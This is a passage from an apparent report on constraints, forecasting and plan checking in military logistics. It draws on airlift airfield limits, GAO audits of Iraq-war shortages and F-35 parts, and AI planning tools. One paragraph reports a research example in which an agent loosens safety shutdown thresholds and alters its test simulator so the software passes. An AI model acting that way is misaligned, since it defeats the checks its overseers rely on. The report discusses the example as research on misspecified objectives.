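If *x* is the number of daily arrivals at the near airfield and *y* the number at the far one, the whole problem is:

- maximise 40(*x* + *y*)
- subject to 3*x* + 4*y* ≤ 60 (aircraft)
- and 6*x* ≤ 4 × 24 (parking)
- with *x* and *y* at least zero.

The aircraft constraint multiplies *x* by three because a three-day trip needs three aircraft for every daily arrival.

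With the constraint in place, the planner can also calculate the benefit of more parking. A fifth spot would raise the near airfield's capacity to 20 arrivals a day. The whole fleet could then use the near route and deliver 800 tons a day, 40 more than with four spots. A sixth spot would add nothing, because the fleet can make at most 20 near trips a day.

Specialists call this kind of figure a shadow price. It measures how much the objective improves when a constraint is loosened by one unit. Here it is 10 tons per extra arrival, because an extra near arrival brings 40 tons but takes three aircraft off the far route, where together they would have delivered 30 tons.

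Without the parking constraint, the planner gives bad advice about spending as well as about flying. It calculates that another parking spot would add nothing and that another aircraft would add 13.3 tons a day. But the extra aircraft would add nothing if it joined the queue at the near airfield. In a real counterpart to this calculation, RAND's study estimated that redistributing the parking space and fuel already available to US aircraft at European airfields, without increasing either, could raise deliveries over the first 30 days by 12 to 13%.

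Unlike the formula above, the U.S. Air Force's formula for airfield capacity multiplies the result by 85%, because aircraft do not arrive at perfectly even intervals. In the example, this would lower the near airfield's capacity to 13.6 arrivals a day and the best plan to 736 tons. The formula also distinguishes six kinds of capacity: parking, fuel, maintenance, cargo handling, operations and a general "working" capacity. The lowest sets the limit.

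For the earthquake relief flights to Kathmandu, the formula gives an airfield capacity of 282.5 tons a day. The 15 C-17s could bring only 208.8 tons, so the airfield was not the limit. It would have been with 21 aircraft, and in that case the pamphlet advises slowing the flow or adding resources at the airfield. The pamphlet's Kathmandu calculation lists only three of the six kinds of capacity on the official checklist and gives a value for only one, perhaps another leftover from the 2011 edition. A planner who copied the calculation would miss the three kinds it leaves out.

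### What the theory predicts

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; NeurIPS 2020) studies a more general version of the problem. It examines what happens when people give a machine an objective that covers only some of the things they care about.

In the model, *L* attributes describe the world, and people are better off whenever any one of them rises. The machine's objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. Resources are finite, so at some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value.

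Their first theorem is that if the machine's changes to the world settle at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum. This is because if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care equally about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each attribute has a value, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even balance gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises each to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at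 zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, people gained at first but lost later.

An attribute's minimum may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the first condition. Each further unit of resources spent on an attribute then brings less benefit, until the benefit is close to zero. If both conditions hold, continued optimisation of any fixed, incomplete list of attributes eventually leaves people worse off than when they started.

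The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model always stays within what is physically possible, but its objective leaves out part of what people value. The airlift planner, by contrast, had the right objective and a false picture of what was possible. The airfield itself then capped the loss. Aircraft queued where everyone could see them, and 640 tons still arrived. If the planner had instead omitted something people value, such as rested crews or the goodwill of a town under the flight path, nothing physical would have stopped the plan from using it up, and the tonnage reports would have looked excellent. That is a reason to search hardest for omitted constraints that nobody would notice the plan breaking.

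In their public reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the NeurIPS reviewers found no error in the proofs but questioned the assumptions. One argued that much of the result follows directly from assuming that more of every attribute is always better and, in several places, that each attribute contributes to the total separately. Another rejected the idea of a machine that can take any action, because the AI systems of 2020 had narrow tasks. General-purpose agents have since weakened that objection, but it still holds for an airlift planner with a fixed list of choices.

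A third reviewer criticised both of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies. In the first, the machine keeps every unmentioned attribute constant, which they show makes any gain in its objective a real gain. The reviewer objected that to keep a growing tree's height constant, the machine would have to keep cutting it. In the second, people regularly revise the objective to name the attributes that matter most at that point. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in. The reviewer pointed out that people would have to know their full preferences to pick those attributes, in which case they could have entered them at the start.

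That objection weakens the guarantee more than the case for the practice. The C-17 pilots could not list all their preferences in advance, but they could point out what was wrong with a schedule. Revising the objective after seeing a plan uses this ability, even if nobody can prove that the revisions will always help.

In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah welcomed the paper for formalising a familiar warning that anything people forget to specify usually ends up at an extreme value. Shah disliked the broader picture of AI risk as a maximiser with the wrong objective, but supposed that this objection was a minority view. An airlift optimiser is a maximiser by design, so the theorem's logic fits it well, but it is less clear how well the logic fits an agent built on a language model.

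*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that optimising an imperfect measure beyond a critical point often reduced true performance in a wide range of simulated environments. In the table above, deliveries likewise rise until 48 aircraft are on the near route and then fall, while the prediction keeps rising.

The harm is not inevitable. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases where pushing the measure up maximises the true goal from cases where doing so minimises the goal. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), optimisation does not cause this harm if the errors in the measure are independent of true value and extreme errors are rare enough. The same paper says that the errors of real reward models, which score an AI system's outputs during training, are probably not independent of true value.

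A missing constraint violates independence. In the airfield example, the errors are all in the plans that look best, because the prediction is exactly right up to 48 aircraft and then the error grows by 13.3 tons with each aircraft added.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that to make an objective safe for an extremely capable agent, people would have to supply roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome cannot be reached. They argue that this total is impossibly large for a complex task.

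In one example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent maintains the software of a power grid, with the objective of reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The designers could rule out either trick once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

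Marklund and colleagues assume in their proof that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or reveals something only about a known group of similar outcomes. People generalise better than that, so less information may be needed in practice. They also show that even a poor objective can be beneficial if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

The airfield example works the same way. Suppose staff start with an even split of the fleet and let the planner move at most ten aircraft from one route to the other. The planner puts 40 aircraft on the near route, and 733 tons arrive. Although the parking limit is still missing, this plan delivers more than either the even split or the unrestricted optimiser's plan. Once someone enters the parking limit, however, the ten-aircraft cap keeps the planner from reaching the best plan, which delivers 760 tons.

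### Finding the missing constraints

Nobody can prove that a list of constraints is complete, but several ways of searching find different kinds of gaps. Interviews work best when the analyst shows people a specific plan, because people who are asked to list the constraints tend to recite the written rules. For example, the person who assigns the parking spots will probably object at once to a plan with 20 arrivals a day at the near airfield. The interviews should therefore include the people who park, fuel and unload the aircraft, as well as the people who plan the flights.

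US joint planning doctrine provides a ready-made set of headings: constraints, restraints and assumptions. A constraint is something higher command requires the plan to do, such as keeping ten aircraft in an airlift ready for medical evacuation. A restraint is something higher command forbids, such as flying over a particular country. An assumption is something planners treat as true without proof because they cannot continue without it, such as that the host government will allow landings at night. Elsewhere in this report, "constraint" covers both requirements and prohibitions.

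A separate heading for prohibitions is useful because people describing a task usually focus on what they want done. A list of assumptions shows what someone must recheck later. The US Air Force also tells air mobility planners to consider the capabilities and limitations of the supporting forces before deploying anyone. These headings are only prompts, though, and orders from a distant headquarters are unlikely to mention a local limit such as four parking spots.

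An analyst can look for missing constraints with little effort by checking plans that people rejected in the past against the planner's current constraints. If the planner accepts a plan that experienced staff refused, either the staff were mistaken or a constraint is missing, and the reason for the refusal may identify it. This works only if somebody kept the rejected plans. The C-17 developers found that the Air Force had thrown out some of its old scheduling data and stored the rest in systems that were hard to reach.

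The theory also suggests searching the planner's output for extreme values. An analyst can list everything that the plan uses to the full, never uses, or uses more heavily than any earlier operation did. In the airfield example, the list would include 20 arrivals at the near airfield and none at the far one. An extreme value is not necessarily an error, since correct plans also reach real limits, so the analyst can check what kept the number from going higher. In the correct plan, parking limits the near airfield to 16 arrivals. In the faulty plan, only the size of the fleet limits it to 20, which should make anyone who knows the airfield suspicious.

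An analyst can look for missing constraints before a plan goes wrong by using the planner to maximise arrivals at each airfield in turn, then flying hours for each type of aircraft, then cargo through each loading point. Nobody would want to carry out these plans, but each shows the most that the stated constraints allow, and the people responsible for the resource can say whether that figure is possible. Shadow prices, which measure how much a little more of each resource would improve the plan, offer a similar check. If they show no benefit from more parking at a notoriously crowded airfield, the planner probably has no parking limit there.

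The search will also turn up constraints that the developers decide to leave out. Rosenthal's paper sets a good example by listing the known omissions with a reason for each. Users who read that list know that THRUPUT II doesn't count the parking space taken up by waiting aircraft, so they can check the space themselves. Someone assigning a long task to a general-purpose agent can write the same kind of list, which is especially useful because it is uncertain how reliably language models infer unstated constraints.

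### Hard limits and penalties

Once people have found a constraint, they have to decide whether the planner may break it and take a penalty. In the airfield example, suppose the developers replace the hard parking limit with a penalty for every daily arrival above 16. Before the penalty, each extra arrival adds 10 tons to the plan's score, which is the limit's shadow price. If the penalty is 5 tons per extra arrival, four extra arrivals lose 20 tons. The overcrowded plan then scores 780 against 760 for the correct one, so the planner still sends the whole fleet to the near airfield. If the penalty is 15 tons, the overcrowded plan scores only 740, and the planner keeps to the limit.

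A penalty that works today can fail when circumstances change. Suppose the far airfield closes. The spare aircraft now have nowhere else to go, so each extra arrival at the near airfield adds 40 tons instead of 10. With the penalty still at 15 tons, the overcrowded plan scores 740 and the plan that stays within the parking limit scores 640. The planner therefore starts breaking the limit during an emergency, when staff have the least time to notice.

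Penalties also make little sense for physical limits. A plan that uses more parking spots than exist includes cargo that will not arrive, whatever the penalty. With legal or safety limits, the problem is that a planner could follow the rule on most days and still break it whenever the cargo was valuable enough, which is usually what the rule exists to prevent.

Hard limits can fail too, by leaving the planner with no plan at all. Morton and colleagues avoided this problem with soft delivery dates. In the example, a hard order for 780 tons a day would produce no plan, while a soft target of 780 would still produce the plan for 760 tons.

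A hard limit also treats an estimate as exact. If the near airfield can really take 16 aircraft a day and someone enters 13 to be safe, the best plan falls from 760 tons to 730. The planner reports no violation and no shortfall, so nobody has a reason to question the 13. If someone enters 16, the plan has no slack, and a queue forms when unloading takes longer than six hours. The Air Force's 85% factor builds in some slack while keeping the limit hard.

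THRUPUT II builds in slack in another way. When there are enough aircraft to deliver everything on time, a small reward makes it choose the plan that leaves the most aircraft unused. Rosenthal wanted to prepare for breakdowns and unforeseen demands, but the spare aircraft would also reduce the effect of a constraint that nobody had entered. The reward helps least when the fleet is too small to deliver everything on time.

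A sensible default is to use hard limits for physics, law and safety, and penalties for targets and preferences. Some constraints need both. For example, a schedule might penalize giving a crew less rest than they prefer, but forbid giving them less than the legal minimum. Developers should compare each penalty with the constraint's shadow price, both on an ordinary day and in the worst conditions they expect, such as when an airfield is closed.

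If the hard limits still leave no feasible plan, somebody has to loosen one of them, which specialists call constraint relaxation. The planner can calculate the smallest change to each limit that would make a plan possible. In the example, a commander who insists on 780 tons a day needs room for 18 arrivals at the near airfield instead of 16. Cutting each aircraft's time on the ground from six hours to five hours and 20 minutes would provide it. The planner should not assume that ground crews can work that fast, and the people who run the airfield should make that judgment.

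## Keeping the planner's data and assumptions current

In the two-airfield example, suppose flooding closes two of the near airfield's four parking spots and nobody updates the planner's limit. The planner will keep sending 16 aircraft a day to an airfield that can now take only eight.

A demand forecast can go out of date even faster, because it may describe a kind of activity that has just ended. The US Army entered the 2003 Iraq war with forecasts that relied heavily on past orders. The fullest public account is *Defense Logistics* (April 2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The auditors examined nine items that troops had reported as scarce and confirmed shortages of seven. Poor forecasts contributed to four of these shortages: track shoes (the metal sections of a tank's track), truck tyres, lithium batteries and packaged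 meals.

### Forecasting a war from past orders

Army Materiel Command, which buys and stocks the Army's spare parts, normally forecast demand with a computer model that averaged the previous 24 months of orders. This method is sensible when units drive about as far as they did the year before. Army regulation indicated that the model should be able to switch to a wartime method, but officials told GAO that it had no such setting.

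For the Iraq war, the command told its item managers, the staff responsible for particular supplies, to forecast from their own expertise instead. Army headquarters gave the command no formal guidance on how many troops would go, how long the war would last or how much they would use. The command gathered some anecdotal information in November 2002. Officials at the Army's tank and vehicle command, which bought track shoes and tyres, said they received no guidance on the operational plans. Their track-shoe staff relied on records that included the 1991 Gulf War and Bosnia.

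| Item | Monthly forecast | Actual monthly demand | Other causes of the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrams tank track shoes | 11,125 | 23,462 (April 2003) | Low war reserves, late funding |
| Bradley vehicle track shoes | 12,787 | 20,678 (April) | Low war reserves, late funding |
| Five-ton truck tyres | 1,497 | 4,800 (April) | Low war reserves, late funding, poor distribution |
| Humvee tyres | 5,800 | 15,224 (June) | Low war reserves, late funding, poor distribution |
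| Packaged meals (cases) | 996,556 | 1,810,800 (March) | Late funding, poor distribution |
| Lithium batteries | Nearly 60,000 | 330,600 (April) | Low war reserves, late funding, limited production |

The 24-month average doesn't fully explain these errors. GAO says in its main text that the managers' judgement replaced the model, but in its appendix on track shoes it says the vehicle command used both the model and judgement. The tyre managers had been averaging 12 months. The case also doesn't show that people forecast worse than software, since both lacked the same facts about the coming war.

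The demand figures should also be read with caution. They count orders from around the world rather than parts that wore out in Iraq. The vehicle command could not vouch for its main track-shoe data, so GAO used figures that the command had reported to its superiors. Units that cannot trace an order may also place it again, and the auditors found many duplicate orders among the Marines. Some of the 55,313 Abrams track shoes ordered in May, five times the forecast, could be duplicates too. But the shortage was real. In June the 3rd Infantry Division reported that 111 of its 185 Abrams tanks could not perform their missions because they lacked supplies, including track shoes.

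### How a moving average falls behind

Suppose units have ordered 100 of a part every month for years, and a war raises demand to 300 a month. After *m* months of war, up to 24, a 24-month average gives:

forecast = [100 × (24 − *m*) + 300 × *m*] ÷ 24

After three months of war, the 24-month average still includes 21 months of peace, so the forecast is 125, or 42% of what the units need.

| Months since demand tripled | 24-month average | Share of need | 12-month average | Share of need |
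|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 33% | 100 | 33% |
| 3 | 125 | 42% | 150 | 50% |
| 6 | 150 | 50% | 200 | 67% |
| 12 | 200 | 67% | 300 | 100% |
| 24 | 300 | 100% | 300 | 100% |

The forecast takes 24 months to catch up, and the backlog lasts longer. If the Army bought what the average predicted each month, and every part arrived immediately, it would be 200 parts short in the first month, and the monthly shortfall would then shrink slightly each month. The shortfalls would add up to 2,500 parts, more than two years of peacetime demand. Once the forecast reached 300, the Army would be buying only enough to fill new orders, so it would still be missing the 2,500 parts.

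Real parts also take time to make. Track shoes took four to six months from contract to delivery. If delivery takes six months, the 125 parts ordered after three months of war arrive in the ninth month, when units still need 300.

A forecast that averages demand over a shorter period reacts sooner, but it can overshoot. In June 2003 the tyre managers switched from a 12-month average to a 30-day one, which GAO says let them build up stock faster. Battery demand peaked at 330,600 in April 2003 and had settled at about 62,000 a month by the autumn. Batteries took six months to produce, so a manager who ordered at April's rate would have received more than five times the monthly need in October. Much of the excess would have gone to back orders, which had reached 900,000 by May, but with a smaller backlog most of it would have sat in a warehouse.

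No averaging period solves the underlying problem. Even a 30-day average calculated in February 2003 would have included no days of the invasion. To forecast the change, the managers needed information about the plan.

### War reserves nobody had recalculated

The Army also kept war reserves, stocks meant to last until factories can increase production. A separate model used the expected size of the force, its equipment, the terrain, and rates of breakage and battle damage to calculate how large the reserves should be. The Army was supposed to update these requirements every year but had not done so since 1999.

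Army Materiel Command told GAO that headquarters had not sent it the latest guidance. An Army official then gave the auditors copies of guidance from 2001, 2003 and 2005, and attributed the delay to other causes, such as trouble with a new database. Whichever account is right, the figures stayed in use for years, and each office could blame something outside its control.

For the most common lithium battery, the reserve requirement was 180,000 for the first 45 days of war, or 4,000 a day. Actual demand in March and April 2003 was nearly 620,000, or about 10,000 a day. Officials said the model had inaccurate rates for battery use and failure. It also left out some of the equipment that ran on the batteries, so both outdated data and an omission made the requirement too low.

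The error in the reserve requirement for five-ton truck tyres was visible in peacetime. The requirement was 259 tyres, but units had ordered 978 in February 2002 alone. The Army held only 16 of the 259 when the war began. In October 2004 the requirement was still 259, and there were two tyres in stock.

The Army's reserve of Abrams track shoes would have passed a check against the requirement, since the Army had 5,623 shoes and the requirement was 5,230. But the requirement itself was too low. An Abrams has 156 shoes, so the stock could refit only 36 tanks, and the 3rd Infantry Division alone started the war with 252.

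### The Marine Corps method

Marine forecasters started from the operation plan. They combined past supply data with the number of people taking part, the distance they would travel and the number of days. Several levels of command reviewed the result. Such a forecast can rise before the first wartime order arrives, which matters because equipment can wear out much faster in war. The Marines' amphibious vehicles took five years' worth of wear in six to eight weeks, 33 to 43 times the normal rate.

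The Marines later compared their forecast with the first 90 days of use. Units had needed 88% of the types of repairable item on the list and 62% of the types of consumable item. GAO noted that the Marine Corps had not checked the quantities. A forecast of ten pumps would therefore have counted as a success even if units had needed 500.

The percentages also leave out anything the Marines needed but had not forecast. A one-item list would score 100% if someone used that item. The 38% of consumable types that nobody ordered could have taken up space on scarce trucks. The Marine method was probably better than the Army's, because its forecasters had the plan, but the published results can't show how much better.

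### Shortages that a better forecast would not have prevented

Troops ran short of lithium batteries even though the Army's communications command had made a good forecast. In the summer of 2002, operational planners asked the command how many batteries the coming operation would need. Using the operation plan and other sources, the command estimated 300,000 to 325,000 a month, very close to the April peak of 330,600. The official monthly forecast, which was separate and based mainly on past orders, was nearly 60,000.

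That autumn the command asked for money to expand production, and it received $38.2 million in early December. Batteries took six months to produce, so the extra output was due around June, after major combat had ended. In late March the Marines reported less than two days' supply, when they were supposed to keep 30. Factories made about 115,000 batteries in April, roughly a third of demand. The battery case is good evidence that access to the plan improves a forecast and that the forecast has to come early enough to act on.

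Late funding also limited the supply of track shoes. In October 2002 the Army released $2.9 billion for supplies, an amount set in a budget prepared two years earlier. By then Army Materiel Command had raised its estimate of the need to $4.8 billion. Funding for track shoes arrived so irregularly that in April 2003, when demand was twice the forecast, Goodyear, the only maker of the Abrams shoe, was in danger of closing its production line for lack of contracts.

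Distribution was a separate problem. Suppliers shipped 140 generators for the Marines' amphibious vehicles, but the battalion that needed them reported receiving only 15. At one point 1.4 million meals sat at a port waiting for transport, so a larger and more accurate order would have added to the backlog. The military had also replaced its usual deployment database with more than 50 deployment orders, and commanders of supply units struggled to get their people and trucks into the early orders.

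Many of these distribution problems were old. GAO's second *Defense Logistics* report (2005) found that combat units had arrived ahead of their support in both the Gulf War and the 2003 war. In 1991, Army units were equipped to communicate up to 90 miles from their main supply bases but operated more than 600 miles from them. In 2003, some distances were again too great for units to send supply data by radio.

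GAO's nine items were all suspected shortages, not a sample of the whole supply system. RAND, whose Arroyo Center does research for the Army, concluded in an annual report that the war reserves and the joint supply chain each "generally met the needs" of deployed forces. Both judgements can be right, because a system can deliver most items adequately and still leave tanks idle for lack of one part.

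GAO reports that the Army has since begun calculating its war reserves every year and has added data from Iraq, and the Marine Corps now plans its reserves from wartime use instead of peacetime averages. These changes are improvements, but they add the assumption that the next war will use up supplies as the last one did. A campaign across Pacific islands might wear out far fewer tank tracks than the war in Iraq did. The auditors had also recommended faster approval of wartime funding, but that did not happen.

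### Spare parts for an earlier version of the aircraft

In Iraq, activity changed faster than the forecasts, but with the F-35 fighter the equipment itself changed. Units deploy with packages of spare parts meant to last the first 20 days. According to GAO's *F-35 Aircraft Sustainment* (2019), the US services share a worldwide pool of parts, but they choose and pay for these packages at least two to three years ahead, to suit the aircraft they are buying at the time. Meanwhile the manufacturer keeps modifying the aircraft. By 2019 there were at least 39 combinations of parts across a little over 350 aircraft.

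When the Marines prepared to deploy F-35s on two ships in 2018, 382 of the 886 parts in the USS *Wasp*'s package did not fit the aircraft being deployed, and neither did 339 of the 768 in the USS *Essex*'s. They included valves, batteries, antennas and pilots' breathing hoses. The Marines also found that one package had too few of more than a dozen kinds of part, because the forecast was not based on the fleet's actual demand.

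Staff exchanged many of these useless parts before the ships sailed, but the replacements came from other units. The programme took 187 parts for the *Wasp* from the Marine base at Iwakuni in Japan. During that deployment, the squadron at Iwakuni had only about 46% of the critical parts it needed in stock and waited an average of 12 days for the rest. The Air Force faced the same problem before a deployment to Japan in 2017, but it sent older, less capable jets that matched the parts it had bought.

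Officials generally called these early deployments successes, and a few mismatches are acceptable when an aircraft is being improved while in service. The larger failure was that the programme had no process for updating a package after buying it. Officials also gave GAO no clear answer about who was responsible for checking the parts.

The programme used an outdated target to decide how many spares to buy for the whole fleet. It bought enough to keep the share of aircraft grounded for lack of parts to 20%, and expected maintenance to ground another 10%, which left at most about 70% ready to fly. In September 2018 the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to reach 80%, but the buying model still used the old target. GAO reported that meeting the order would require cutting the share grounded for lack of parts to 10%, at an initial cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The Defense Department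 later decided that buying more parts was unjustified until it had fixed other problems, such as slow repairs.

Since January 2021 the F-35 maintenance contract has required a review of the packages before every deployment and every two years. A review shortly before departure can find a mismatch, but it may then be too late to buy new parts, so the unit would have to borrow them from another. A plan with annual updates was still awaiting final approval in August 2026, more than seven years after the original report, and GAO considers its recommendation only partially addressed. Meanwhile, the US fleet has grown to more than 800 aircraft, according to GAO's 2026 count.

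### What newer forecasting tools have shown

The US military is buying AI tools to forecast demand, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for all the services, currently uses methods that depend on historical data and contribute to stockouts, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting. The agency's paper *Transforming Defense Logistics Planning* sets out a five-step process for adopting machine learning, taken from a book by the forecasting specialist Nicolas Vandeput. The paper describes intentions and reports no measured gain in accuracy.

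The agency does have results from a narrower tool, which tracks its own handling equipment. Reports that used to take about 45 days now take two or three minutes, an official told the Defense Logistics Agency's news service, and the better view of what it owned let the agency avoid about $10 million in unnecessary purchases. The tool also helps find data-entry errors. This helps keep a planner's data current, but counting a warehouse's forklifts is much easier than predicting how many tyres a war will use.

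Two Army contracts are closer to the Iraq problem. Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software* (2026) describes an 18-month contract, announced in June, for a program that forecasts all kinds of supplies for an army corps. The Defense Post's *US Army Advances AI Tools for High-Risk Logistics Planning* reports that C3 AI will develop a system to forecast a brigade's parts, fuel and ammunition. Neither article includes results from use.

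Gallatin's program will go through a series of exercises, which Defence Blog regards as a realistic test. Exercises can show whether staff understand the program and whether it can handle messy data. They are weaker evidence about wartime demand, because when a simulation supplies the losses and fuel use, a forecast can match it closely just by using the same assumed rates. A stronger test would give the program only the information available in October 2002 and compare its forecast with the orders of April 2003.

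A machine learning model can use far more information than a moving average, including distance driven, temperature and the age of each vehicle. But if it is trained only on peacetime data, it still has to extrapolate to a war. Someone has to supply the number of troops going and what they will do, as the operational planners did for the batteries.

Fresh data can also be false. *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a warning from General Randall Reed, head of US Transportation Command, that enemies could manipulate algorithms and lead planners into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". A planner that reacts quickly is more exposed to this. In the example above, one month of faked orders at the wartime rate would raise the 24-month average from 100 to 108, but a 30-day average from 100 to 300. Staff who shorten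 the averaging period should therefore check large jumps against a second source, such as vehicle mileage.

### A list of assumptions

A planner's operators can manage all this with a list of assumptions. Each entry needs an owner, an expiry date and a sign that would show the assumption has failed. The entries below are invented but modelled on the Iraq and F-35 cases.

| Assumption | Owner | Expires | Sign that it has failed |
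|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 troops will deploy in the first 30 days | Deployment planner | At each new deployment order | Orders already cover more than 50,000 |
| Tyre demand will resemble last year's | Tyre manager | After 30 days, or at any deployment order | A month's orders exceed the forecast by half |
| New batteries will arrive six months after funding | Contracts officer | Every three months | A factory misses a delivery or runs short of contracts |
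| The spare parts fit the aircraft | Squadron maintenance officer | When either the parts or the aircraft change | A part number doesn't match the aircraft's records |

The first entry comes from the Defense Logistics Agency's meals forecast. The agency's model could handle wartime demand, and GAO found its estimates accurate for every month except March 2003. The forecast assumed a 30-day supply for 50,000 people, but 100,000 deployed in that time. Whoever was issuing the deployment orders could have seen that the assumption was wrong before the extra troops needed meals.

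The owner should be one named person who can get the information and change the figure. Naming an office is too vague, as the dispute over war reserve guidance illustrates. The owner doesn't have to be the person who runs the planner. A tyre manager can own the tyre forecast but can't know the size of an invasion force, so someone who knows it should own that entry.

An assumption's expiry date should depend on how long a correction takes. If staff review a figure once a year and the parts take six months to arrive, an error that appears just after one review can affect supplies for 18 months. A monthly review cuts that to seven months. Some assumptions should expire after an event instead of on a date, because a deployment order can suddenly make last year's demand irrelevant.

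The sign of failure should be a number or an event that someone can check without much judgement. Orders for five-ton truck tyres rose 22% between February and April 2002 with no invasion under way, so an alarm set at 10% above forecast would go off too often. That rise would not have triggered an alarm set at 50%, but orders in April 2003, at more than three times the forecast, would have.

The sign also has to come from a reliable source. In their July 2003 status reports, the 4th Infantry Division's battalions rated about 84% of their Bradleys fit for their missions. The division later reviewed that period, put the figure at 32%, and blamed shortages of track shoes and related parts. An alarm linked to the status reports would not have gone off. The F-35's maintenance system, ALIS, also had faulty records.

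A large planner has thousands of inputs, too many for each to have an owner. Staff can choose which to list by raising and lowering each input by a plausible amount and checking whether the plan changes. When a listed assumption expires, the planner can keep working, but it should mark every result that depends on the old figure. It should not place a large order based on that figure until the owner has confirmed or replaced it.

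The same list works for a general-purpose agent. A person asking an agent to spend several weeks arranging a conference might list the room price, the number of guests and the cancellation terms. Because nobody can directly correct the world model inside the language model, the instructions should tell the agent to look up the listed facts at the start and again before any step that would be expensive to reverse, such as paying the deposit.

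## Checking a plan before and during execution

A plan built from current data can still break a limit that nobody entered. Staff can look for such mistakes with automatic constraint checks, then simulation, a replay of past operations, a review by the people who will carry out the plan, and finally a limited trial. Each check takes more time than the one before. Once the plan is under way, someone has to monitor it and repair it when conditions change.

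A checker built from the planner's own data will repeat the planner's omissions. In the two-airfield example, the planner with no parking limit sends 20 aircraft a day to an airfield that can take 16. A checker that reads the same tables also has no parking limit, so it passes the plan. A simulation built on those tables lands all 20 aircraft and reports 800 tons a day, however many times staff run it.

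Suppose a planner lacks a constraint one time in ten, and a separately built checker lacks it one time in five. If the two omissions are unrelated, both programs miss the constraint one time in 50. If the checker copies the planner's data, both miss it one time in ten, and the checker catches none of the planner's omissions. Real checkers usually fall between these cases, because separate teams tend to use the same official tables and forget the same things.

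### Automatic constraint checks

An automatic check compares each line of a finished plan with the rules. If an optimiser has already enforced those rules, its plan should always pass, and a failure points to a fault in the software. The check is more useful after people edit the plan or a limit changes. It takes seconds, so staff can run it after every edit.

Air Mobility Command has used a check of this kind for airfield capacity. *An integer programming approach to support the US Air Force's air mobility network* (Koepke, Armacost and colleagues, 2008) describes a "MOG master" who watched the limits at every airfield. Excel macros warned the MOG master of likely violations but did not suggest fixes.

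Such warnings are only as accurate as the limits they rely on. Koepke and colleagues found that the command's actual schedule for a six-hour period in March 2003 overfilled several airfields. Frankfurt reached a load of 30 against a limit of 20, and Kuwait 16 against a limit of 8, with large aircraft counting for more (four for a C-5, two for a C-130). But the command did not control the airfields and had trouble collecting their limits, so the researchers set most of them using cautious estimates from two months of traffic. Some of the overcrowding may therefore have been a false alarm, and staff learn to ignore a checker that gives many false alarms.

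### Simulation

Simulating a plan can expose problems that can't be seen in any single line of it, such as a queue that forms when three late aircraft land together. DART's users simulated their deployment plans for this reason, but a simulation cannot show the effect of anything its builders left out.

*Linking Warfighting and Logistics*, by Sinex, Basile and colleagues, describes two matching gaps of this kind in military models. Logistics models scheduled transport with little or no allowance for enemy attack, while combat models generally assumed that unlimited supplies would arrive. A plan could pass both kinds of model and still fail as soon as an enemy hit a port.

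In the late 1990s, a team led by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory linked a logistics model, ELIST, to a combat model, Thunder. The two models paused at intervals to exchange results. An attack on a port in Thunder slowed the flow of supplies in ELIST, and a shortage in ELIST could cancel strike missions in Thunder. A fighter squadron could have 50 to 100 entries in the deployment database, and it could not start fighting until everything listed in them had arrived.

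Linking the models closed one gap, but the demonstration covered only transport within the war zone and assumed that everything reached the ports there on schedule. The average mission in the Gulf War airlift ran 10.5 hours late, but a plan that depended on punctual arrivals would still have passed this simulation.

Newer planning tools have also had their first tests in simulation. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a program from the Army Research Laboratory that uses a language model to write battle plans, which the US military calls courses of action. The researchers tested it in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, where it had to get 16 units across a river, destroy an enemy force of 17 units and seize an objective. It could order units either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular unit. The score rose by 10 points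 for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It fell by 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge.

Using only text and no human comments, COA-GPT outscored the earlier AI programs on average. The best version's average score was 3.4% below a human expert's. But COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods did. The score only partly reflects these losses, because trading one unit for an enemy unit leaves it unchanged. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the losses came from giving each unit a single order at the start. The human expert and the earlier programs could give new orders throughout the battle, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of a plan from the ability to change it.

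For each version, COA-GPT wrote five plans and the researchers ran each one ten times. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so repeated runs of one plan add little information, and the 50 runs for each version are closer to five tests. The enemy held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol, so the test doesn't show how the plans would do against an opponent who reacted. Human comments raised the scores, but they were the same two prepared instructions each time. The test therefore shows that the program could follow good advice, but not whether a busy commander would have thought of it.

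These results come from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. In *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the Army Research Laboratory describes regular experiments with soldiers and promises planning in seconds instead of hours or days, but reports no measured outcomes.

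### Replaying past operations

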